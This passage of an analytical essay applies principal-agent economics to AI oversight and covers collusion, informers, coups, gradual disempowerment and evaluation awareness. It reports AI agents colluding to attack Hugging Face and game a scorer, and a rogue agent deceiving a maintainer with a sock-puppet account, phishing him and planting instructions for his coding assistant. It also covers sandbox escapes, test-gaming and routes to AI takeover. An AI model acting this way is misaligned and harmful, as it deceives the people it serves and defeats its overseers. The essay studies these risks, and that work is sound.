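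Suppose a job costs an agent 60, the client would pay up to 100, and she doesn't know the cost. An agent without competitors can charge 100 and keep 40. If a second agent can do the same job for 60, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 60. They could instead agree to charge 100 and share the work, which would earn each of them 20 per job on average. But either could charge 99 and take nearly the whole 40 once, after which the agreement would collapse. If an agent values each job at a fraction δ of the one before, it keeps to the agreement only if

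20/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, that is, if δ ≥ 0.5.

With ten agents, each one's share is only 4 per job, and the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.9. An instance that ends with its current job has a δ of zero, so it would always undercut the others. Because it ends so soon, it is hard to punish but also unreliable as a cartel member.

This calculation assumes that each agent cares only about its own income. Ten copies that cared about the same cause would only reduce their joint gain by undercutting each other, and adding more copies wouldn't change that. As with thick identity, the result depends on whether copies want the same things, and they might not. Two instances of one model, one bargaining for a buyer and the other for a seller, may each pursue only their own client's interest.

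Competition between copies also doesn't restrain the company that owns the weights. If all ten agents run on one company's model, the company can set the price at 100 and keep the 40 itself. Clients benefit only if another developer offers a comparable model or the weights are public.

Competition helps the queen less when the problem is hidden effort. A rival who offered to serve her for less than the minister's bonus of 25 would not work hard, so she would gain nothing by hiring him for a single year. In a longer relationship, a ready replacement helps her because she can threaten to dismiss the minister.

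Agents also compete only on what their clients can judge. The listeners in the persuasion experiments couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so rivals for such clients would compete to be convincing. Clients can be unaware of some dangers altogether, a problem that Carlier and Davidson found economists had rarely modelled. A rival has a reason to point these dangers out, but it must notice them first, and a copy of the original agent may not.

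### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally included target programs that can't be broken into by the permitted method, and that these make up 30–40% of the total. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave each other messages, and began to cooperate.

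Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how a group of AI agents behaved. Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could be marked as passing tasks they couldn't do. They wrongly believed that the scorer made the check they were trying to fool.

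A human conspiracy of this size would be very hard to keep secret. If each of 700 people had an independent 1% chance of going to the authorities, the chance that nobody did would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. The formula for correlated failure also applies here, with silence in place of a missed fault. If all the members make the same decision in 60% of cases and decide independently in the rest, the chance that nobody informs rises to about 59%.

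The investigators found no agent that alerted a human. Between three and six considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed passwords and keys wasn't part of its task, and others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one. An agent that found a private key did call for urgent containment, but on the agents' own message board.

A few agents dissented in smaller ways. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, and complied when another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. This dissent rarely made much difference, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. One agent acknowledged that it was going beyond its task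 but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents also ended their own runs for the others' benefit. They volunteered for experiments that could crash them or ruin their chance of finishing their task, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a very large budget agreed after the others urged it to sacrifice itself. It believed it had already spoiled its chances of a pass and so had little to lose.

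This behaviour doesn't prove that copies share goals, even though it harmed the conspiracy's members and helped the group as a whole. The agents had different tasks, but many faced the same obstacle, so information about the scorer was useful to nearly all of them. The investigators had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. One agent that had proposed a risky experiment dropped its own version just before submitting its work, because it thought the danger to its task was too great. Agents also quarrelled over shared tools, and some began to sign their messages after others had posted under the wrong name.

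The agents may also have thought they were following instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the message board was full of assignments. Nobody had asked any of them to watch the others or given them a way to report misconduct. Accountants and compliance officers uncover a lot of fraud because it is their job to look for it. The incident is strong evidence that many agents with separate tasks won't necessarily include an informer, but weaker evidence about agents whose job is to inform.

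### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six closely resembled questions from an earlier post by the investigators, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they flag in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

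The remaining 5% or so were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators relied on the same model to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. It made errors they didn't catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. So the finding that no agent alerted a human rests mostly on a search by a model that had taken part in the attack.

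But the same search also provides some evidence that a model can be a useful informer even when it is one of the suspects. Once people had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for misconduct, it found many examples, including falsified records and plans to deceive the scorer. The search doesn't show how much the model left out.

### Restoring independence

Using models from different developers seems to do little about shared errors. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google models. Different developers may help more against collusion. A company has a commercial reason to expose faults in a competitor's model, and its own model may be less likely to protect that competitor's model than a copy of itself. The July incident doesn't test this, because both models involved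 came from OpenAI.

Changing how models are trained has also done little so far to make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues gave small open models some extra reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the models' errors fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. This training was very brief, and starting from different data might do more. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough.

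Errors are much less correlated between leading models and small open ones, at 0.07. But the small models chose the wrong response about 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the leading models. On these averages, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, slightly less than the 5.3% for two leading models from different companies. They would also disagree in 35% of cases instead of 11%, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. On tasks where the small model can only guess, its errors are independent of the leading model's, but its review adds nothing.

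A principal can estimate her reviewers' overlap by planting faults and recording which ones they miss together. But the average correlation alone can mislead her. When Hossain and colleagues changed an answer key so that the errors fell where a biased group of judges tended to agree, the correlation between the judges' votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The test also reveals little about how reviewers would handle faults beyond human ability, because people can plant only faults they understand.

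Rewards for reporting could make collusion harder without making the agents any less alike. Competition authorities often spare the first member of a cartel to confess from punishment, so every member worries that another will confess first. In the earlier example, a colluding instance with one job left would take any reward above 20. But copies with a shared goal would compare the reward with what the accused copy stood to lose. Neither would inform if the penalty was larger, and if the reward was larger, they could profit by committing offences and turning each other in.

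For an instance that cares about its task, the reward could be a better score. OpenAI could have given agents credit for showing that a task was impossible, which would also have removed much of their reason to cheat. Agents would have to get less credit for this than for an honest attempt at a possible task, or they would give up too easily. Someone would also have to check claims that a task is impossible, and that isn't always easy to tell with ExploitGym tasks.

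False reports could be a bigger problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve serious misconduct, and informers report 9 of those along with 1% of the innocent runs. People would receive about 109 reports, and only about one in twelve would be true. That might still be manageable, because a report that points to a particular message or file takes much less time to check than a whole transcript. A principal could reward only the reports that people had confirmed, provided they could understand the evidence.

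## Dependence on other people's cooperation

Informers matter less when an agent can't do serious harm without help. A surgeon who wants to perform a needless operation needs an anaesthetist, and a general who wants to seize power needs soldiers. The anaesthetist and the soldiers can prevent the harm by refusing to take part. They don't have to know everything the surgeon or the general knows, and nobody has to prove anything in court. This kind of control can work even when the capability gap is very large, as long as the more capable party can't act alone.

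### Why nobody rules alone

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal by nature because even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought they were even more equal in mind than in strength, because practical judgement comes from experience and everyone gains about the same amount of it in equal time. He made an exception for science and "the arts grounded upon words", which few people master. AI has advanced furthest in these skills, and a developer can train a model on more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime.

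A century earlier, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie had argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that one man can hold down millions because the millions do it for him. They supply the eyes that watch them and the hands that beat them, so they could bring him down without touching him if they stopped serving. He thought they kept serving because people at each level had something to lose if the ruler fell. The five or six people around a tyrant who profit from his rule protect him more than his guards do. Those six have six hundred people profiting under them, and the six hundred have six thousand.

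Refusing is also dangerous for anyone who does it alone. Suppose a clerk loses 10 if he refuses and too few others join him, while a refusal that succeeds is worth 5 to everyone who took part. If *p* is the chance that enough others join, he refuses only if

5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above two-thirds.

A subordinate may hate the ruler and still obey because he doubts that his colleagues would also disobey. Rulers therefore try hard to stop people from learning what their neighbours think.

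### Creatures too weak to resist

In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could not refuse us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls the passage controversial and connects it with Hume's view that justice requires a rough equality of power. Annette Baier observes in *Hume on Resentment* that the creatures could obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but would have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties.

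Hume thought something similar had already happened in America, where Europeans had felt so superior to the native peoples that they were tempted to drop all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

If an AI were capable enough, people could be the weaker species. Many philosophers reject Hume's claim that nothing is owed in justice to the powerless, but Hume was also predicting how the strong behave, and that prediction could be right even if he was wrong about morality. Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace through trade wouldn't help people in that position, who would have to rely on the AI to treat them gently.

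### Corporations as a precedent

Some people think we can already test these fears by looking at corporations. A large company has more knowledge and working hours than any person, and it pursues goals that nobody would choose for humanity as a whole. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace takes a standard argument that superhuman AI would probably end in catastrophe and replaces AI with corporations. In her version, corporations pursue goals, it is hard to give them goals that match human values, and their superior abilities should help them gather power until they control the future. This version reads almost as well as the original, yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity, so Grace concludes that the original argument proves too much.

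She considers the reply that corporations "are made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", or aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous, and says that the argument about AI should then mention these differences. That is fair, but the difference about humans is easy to add. Every order a chief executive gives passes through people who can refuse it, leak it or resign, and who have to live with the results. An AI system that runs a business through other AI systems might face none of these constraints.

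It is less clear how much human employees restrain a company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. Thousands of people worked for these companies, and some knew what the research showed. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at Brown & Williamson, told American television viewers about it in 1996. His disclosures did a great deal of damage to the industry, but by then cigarettes had already killed millions of people.

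Another reply to Grace is that her comparison is too mild. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, so they are a better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do. Governments also have a much worse record than companies. Officials, soldiers and neighbours have carried out genocides, so needing people to carry out a plan doesn't guarantee that any of them will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has still limited governments, because even the worst states required living people to run them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

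Corporations also aren't superhuman in quite the relevant way. A company can design an airliner that no single engineer could, but somebody can explain each part to an outsider. AI Impacts makes the related point in a note that if the hardest mathematics problem any person can solve is at level nine, human society as a whole can't solve one at level ten. The first AI to do so might be only slightly better than the best mathematician and still be ahead of everybody put together.

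Grace's comparison shows that people can live with powerful organisations whose goals only partly overlap with their own, and that misalignment need not be deadly. But the evidence comes entirely from organisations staffed by people. It applies well to a company that gives its staff AI assistants and much less well to an A-corp, which would legally be a company but have no employees.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

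In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev included the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry. Their coup failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by letting a small group seize power without persuading many people to help.

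They describe three ways it might happen. A head of state or a company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to that leader or company. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that would persist as armies and ministries adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. None of these requires a misaligned AI, and in the first two the AI does exactly what whoever controls it intended.

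A simple model shows how replacing people affects their power to resist. A regime has 1,000 posts, filled by people or AI systems, and keeps functioning as long as at least 700 are working. The model assumes that AI systems never refuse to work.

| Posts filled by AI | People still employed | Refusals needed to stop the regime | Share of employees who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 301 | 30% |
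| 400 | 600 | 301 | 50% |
| 600 | 400 | 301 | 75% |
| 700 | 300 | No number is enough | – |

The number of refusals needed stays the same, but they have to come from a shrinking group. A ruler could also keep his most loyal people and automate the rest, which would make a 75% refusal rate much harder to reach than it looks. By the time AI fills 700 posts, the remaining 300 people can no longer stop the regime, even though they still have jobs.

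In the model, all posts are interchangeable. But if only thirty people can repair the power supply and nothing works without it, those thirty can stop the regime whatever the other 970 do. People's remaining leverage therefore depends less on the share of work that AI has taken over than on whether a ruler could do without the particular people who remain.

Developers could try to give AI systems a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems not to help anyone take power illegally, and to check models for secret loyalties before governments rely on them. This could work better than a human conscience in one respect, because a developer could train every copy of a model to refuse. But whoever controls the next round of training could also remove that refusal from every copy, whereas a general has to win over his officers one at a time.

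A reader who commented on the report thought that such a coup would also make it easier for AI to take power for itself. Anyone attempting one has to trust the AI to carry it out, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. In getting rid of the people who could refuse him, the dictator would also lose the people who could have protected him from the AI. The same reader pointed out that if the AI did hand power to the person who had asked for it, that would be evidence that alignment was working, though it would be little comfort to everyone else.

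### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. They distinguish two ways in which economies, cultures and states stay roughly in line with what people want. One is explicit and includes voting, boycotts and strikes. The other is implicit and exists because these systems can't run without people. They suspect that the implicit kind has a larger effect, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

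Companies make what ordinary people want mostly because ordinary people have money, and they have money because companies need their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States have similarly needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive government.

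If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in charge of defence fears falling behind its rivals. Each decision to use AI may be sensible on its own, and each AI system may do what its owner asks. People might also get richer for much of this time. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages rise while a few tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. By then, voters might still choose their governments but know little about how AI systems carry out those governments' decisions.

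Redistribution would help with the loss of wages, but it would also reverse who depends on whom. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, whereas one that taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income could threaten to stop paying them.

The best evidence for this comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on revenue from oil or other resources. Their governments don't need broad taxation and can use the resource money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and their citizens tend to have less say in how they are governed. However, Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it remains one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its police, courts and army.

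Pensioners fit the theory less well. They mostly don't work or fight, yet democracies treat them quite generously, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. This suggests that explicit control can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who identify with them, and AIs don't share the workers' expectation of becoming pensioners themselves.

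*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI keeps progressing uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption is questionable, because a government facing mass unemployment might halt the process while it still could, and households without wages would buy less from the companies building AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion before that happens, as the tobacco industry did. The outcome probably depends on how quickly people lose their jobs. If it takes thirty years, they have several elections in which to react while they can still strike, but they may have only one if it takes three.

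### What AI still needs from people

At present, AI is in a much weaker position than any tyrant. It runs on chips, and the most advanced chips depend on machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, assembles from parts made by thousands of suppliers. It also needs electricity, cooling and people to replace broken equipment. If those people stopped working, the data centres would start to fail, and the AI could not repair a broken transformer, however intelligent it was.

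Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this distinction between intelligence and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. An AI gets power only if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking some. They expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. Hospitals treat new surgeons this way, but the approach offers less protection against a system that behaves well only until it has enough power. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to make organisations hand over decisions sooner.

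*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar, is one of the more careful attempts to estimate how long AI would take to do without people entirely. They suppose that AI can do all mental work and that robots can do all physical work using roughly today's technology. On those assumptions, they estimate that robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year. If robots could initially do the work of a million people, seven doublings would bring that to 128 million, so replacing most of the workforce behind chips, energy and mining might take something like seven years. If each doubling took two years, it would take fourteen.

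The estimate is very rough, and it starts from the point when robots can already do everything. A factory that automates 99% of its tasks still stops if nobody can do the other 1%. Machines are worst at varied physical work in cramped or unfamiliar places, such as tracing a leak behind a wall. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would have to wait until it had automated the last of these jobs. This gives an ambitious AI a reason to keep people cooperative for years, and people can use that time if they know they need it.

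Dependence also only restrains an AI if the people it depends on can stop cooperating without doing too much harm. A power company can't easily cut off a misbehaving AI if the same grid supplies a hospital. As banks, hospitals and water companies come to rely on AI, switching it off also hurts the people who do it. La Boétie's subjects lost nothing by withdrawing their service because they needed nothing from their tyrant, but we might lose a lot by withdrawing ours from an AI.

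### Buying and persuading helpers

An AI that needs people to do work for it may be able to hire them. People take jobs from companies whose owners they have never met, and few electricians ask what a client plans to do with the building. La Boétie's tyrant had to let his helpers see at least some of what they were helping with, but an AI could divide a harmful project into harmless pieces. One contractor could lease a warehouse, another could wire it and a third could deliver the equipment, without any of them learning enough to have a reason to refuse.

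An AI could also gain power by asking people for it. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems can't own property or vote but are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that people will hand them power after hearing that the systems are an oppressed minority who suffer. People's main protection in her scenario is that they understand what the systems want.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters and professional canvassers don't really settle this, because giving away a few more pence of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice and changing your mind about a policy usually requires none. Nobody has shown that an AI could talk a soldier into treason more effectively than a human recruiter could. But most of the help an AI would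 need is much closer to a small favour than to treason.

### The student and the maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get one such favour from a stranger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent.

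That agent wrongly believed it could reach its target by infecting a real open-source project called myNetwork. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had found in its test environment. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code, but only the project's maintainer could accept it.

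Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas with no responsibility for the project, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent edited the change to look harmless, said that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had done a separate review and found the change helpful. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request.

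The agent had also tried to get around the maintainer. It sent him emails with malicious downloads to steal the credentials that would let it approve the change itself, and it hid instructions for his AI coding assistant in a message on another of his projects. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

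AISI can't say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, because it couldn't tell when the agent believed it was acting in the real world, and because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led agents to think the task was impossible within the rules. But the tactics have worked before. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the overworked maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and inserted a back door. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance in March 2024 while investigating why his logins were taking half a second too long.

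The maintainer's refusal therefore gives less reassurance than a soldier's. A ruler needs thousands of people to keep cooperating, so many of them have a chance to stop him. An agent that wants to slip malicious code into any one of many projects needs only one maintainer to make a mistake. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that tries 300 projects has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Requiring two maintainers to approve every change would cut this to about 3% if each independently had the same 1% chance of being fooled. Their mistakes might not be independent, since an agent can manipulate both of them, and the second account on myNetwork was there to make one review look like two.

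## Shared human motives and professional norms

Demir had no duty to check myNetwork, and nobody paid him to read its code or argue with a stranger about it. Institutions rely on a lot of behaviour like this that they don't pay for. Most people dislike lying, feel shame, want their colleagues' respect and recoil from killing large numbers of strangers.

It is much less clear that an AI system has these motives. Here, an AI's "motive" means a steady tendency in its behavior, such as reporting its own mistakes, and implies nothing about feelings. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a similar convention in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, where saying that an agent plans means that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

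### What shame saves the queen

The queen's minister shows what such a motive can be worth to an employer. He needed a bonus of 25 to work hard, which gave him an agency rent of 10. Suppose that coasting makes him ashamed, and that he would give up 4 to avoid the feeling. He now works hard if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b* − 4, that is, if *b* ≥ 15.

He expects to receive 12 for effort that costs him 10, so his rent falls from 10 to 2. If avoiding the shame is worth 5 to him, a bonus of 12.5 is enough and he earns no rent. The crown then keeps 70, as much as it would if the queen could watch him work.

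An arrangement designed for this minister fails if his replacement dislikes effort just as much but feels no shame. With a bonus of 12.5, the replacement gains 5 by coasting and nothing by working hard. The queen could take years to notice that he is coasting, because the contract hasn't changed and she sees only success or failure.

An AI might also lack most people's dislike of work. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that developers can in principle design an AI's reward so that it never shirks. An agent without human motives may therefore be better in some ways and worse in others.

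### Why patients trust doctors

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Arrow asked why medicine differs from an ordinary market. A patient can't try an operation before buying it, knows much less than her doctor about whether it will help, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did. Insurance against disappointing treatment would protect her, but insurers can't separate bad treatment from bad luck well enough to sell it. Arrow argued that when a market fails like this, other social institutions develop that partly make up for the failure.

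Patients and doctors can't write a contract that covers every decision, so they rely largely on professional ethics. People expect a doctor, unlike a salesman, to recommend what the patient needs regardless of how it affects his own income, and to tell the truth when he certifies that someone is ill.

Some of Arrow's critics thought he was too generous to doctors. He counted a reluctance to advertise or compete openly on price among their norms, but that reluctance also keeps fees high. Norms don't remove the influence of money. Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings found in 1996 that where births were falling, American obstetricians performed more caesareans, which paid better than ordinary deliveries. But if a patient had to assume her surgeon was only trying to make a sale, she would need a second surgeon to check every decision, and a third to check the second.

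Medical schools teach professional norms to students who already care what their teachers and colleagues think of them. The schools would have much less influence over students who didn't.

### How honest people are when nobody can check

Economists have measured honesty with experiments in which participants typically roll a die in private, report the number and get more money for a higher one. The experimenter can't tell whether any particular person lied, but knows that honest reports would average 3.5.

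*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 means that reports match what honesty would produce and 1 means that everyone claims the best-paid result, the average was about 0.23. If a die paid a dollar per point, the average report would be about 4.1 instead of 3.5. People gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the payments from a few cents to $50 made little difference.

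Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to test possible explanations. The results best fit the explanation that people want both to be honest and to look honest. For example, participants lied less when the experimenter could see the true number. So part of their honesty depends on having an audience. Also, $50 is far less than a corrupt banker could steal.

Reluctance to hurt people is also less dependable than we might hope. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men gave a stranger what they believed were the strongest available electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Many trembled and protested as they did it. Institutions have more trouble when authority or financial incentives conflict with people's decent motives, which is one reason they also use audits and penalties.

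### Judging unwatched conduct from watched conduct

An employer who can't watch a cashier all day has to guess how he behaves when she isn't looking, and she can't infer much from observing him once. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in different settings. A child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted the same child's honesty in another.

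A long record is much better evidence. Suppose one applicant in ten would steal, and each year a thief has a 20% chance of getting a mark on his record. Only 11% of thieves would still have a clean record after ten years. If honest applicants always have clean records, only about 1.2% of the applicants with ten clean years would be thieves.

This inference relies on what the employer knows about human lives. The applicant has spent decades among other people, mostly without knowing who would later ask about him, and it is hard to fake honesty for that long. His conscience developed before the job existed. She has also met enough people to have a rough idea of how many steal and what tempts them.

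She would know none of this about a new AI model. Its developers may have trained it on tasks similar to those they use to test it. If they check every answer during training, a model that is always honest earns the same reward as one that is honest only when it expects a check. Both models are then equally likely to score well on a similar test, so a high score doesn't help distinguish them.

Suppose there is again a one-in-ten chance that a model would misbehave when unwatched, but a bad model recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them. It misbehaves in 20% of the rest, so each test has a 1% chance of exposing it. After ten clean tests, the chance that the model is bad has fallen only from 10% to about 9%.

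Developers can run far more than ten tests, and 500 would have a more than 99% chance of exposing this bad model. But that calculation assumes that the model's chance of recognising one test is independent of whether it recognises the others. If every test contains the same clue, the model may recognise them all, and 500 clean results would then provide little more evidence than one.

### Models that notice the test

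Evaluation awareness, an AI's ability to tell when someone is testing it, complicates some otherwise encouraging results that Anthropic published in November 2026 about Claude Mythos 5.2. The company ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

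However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (a version of the same model with stricter safeguards) also flagged suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement could come from better motives or from a better ability to recognise tests.

In Anthropic's behavioural audits, investigators used tools for examining a model's internal states. A separate model then judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says very little about what the awareness changed. A model that becomes more careful in a test is a different problem from one that plays along with what it takes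 to be a fictional story.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly in a single environment where models could take a forbidden shortcut. When a line was added to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used an unusual environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the pattern is common, though, a clean test record would greatly overstate how well the model behaves outside tests.

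People also behave better when someone is watching, as the die-rolling experiments found. But an employer can guess how much better from a lifetime of experience with people, and no one has comparable experience with a newly released model.

### Where an AI's motives might come from

Some people expect AI systems to acquire fairly human motives because they learn from human writing. To predict what people will write next, a model has to learn what they consider cruel, dishonest or shameful. Developers can then train it to act consistently like a decent person. The model also learns how liars and murderers behave, so this training has to select the right character from the many the model could imitate.

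In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than many people think they need to be, and to avoid even white lies. It suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its place, then adjust for how its own situation differs. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. In a line that cheema quotes, it asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it.

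If the training worked, Claude would have many of the qualities Arrow thought patients relied on in doctors. But the constitution describes a goal, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that imperfect training could give a model harmful values.

Others think training could produce goals that no human has. Training rewards conduct that graders can see, and many different motives can lead to the same conduct. A model rewarded for honest reports might come to value honesty, the approval of whoever reads the report, or some feature of reports that graders happen to like. These motives would have the same effects until a false report was more likely to win approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how a scoring program worked, and codes of professional ethics were not written to address that temptation.

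Neither view has to be right about every model. One system might have learned human norms well in most situations and something quite strange in a few others.

### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what AI models value. They gave each model many pairs of outcomes, asked which one it preferred, and looked for a scale of value that would explain its choices. Larger models were more consistent. For example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hadfield and Koh note that this behaviour fits expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model of rational choice. This is roughly what you'd expect if a model had real preferences.

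Some of those preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, lives in China above lives in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Most people would reject these rankings, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend them.

It is hard to know how seriously to take such results. A model forced to choose between two outcomes can't say they are equally good, so a slight bias can look like a firm preference. In other experiments from 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent values changed when the format of the questions changed. Hadfield and Koh cite this work as one reason not to treat AI agents as functionally human. A choice between two sentences may also be a poor guide to what a model would do if it controlled a bank account.

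### Bad training that spreads

Better evidence comes from training a model to do one bad thing and seeing what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended violence or argued that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave none. On a broader set of questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

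In a control experiment, the code was just as flawed, but users had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The model trained on this code did not become broadly misaligned. So the change depended on whether writing the code betrayed the user, and not on the flaws alone.

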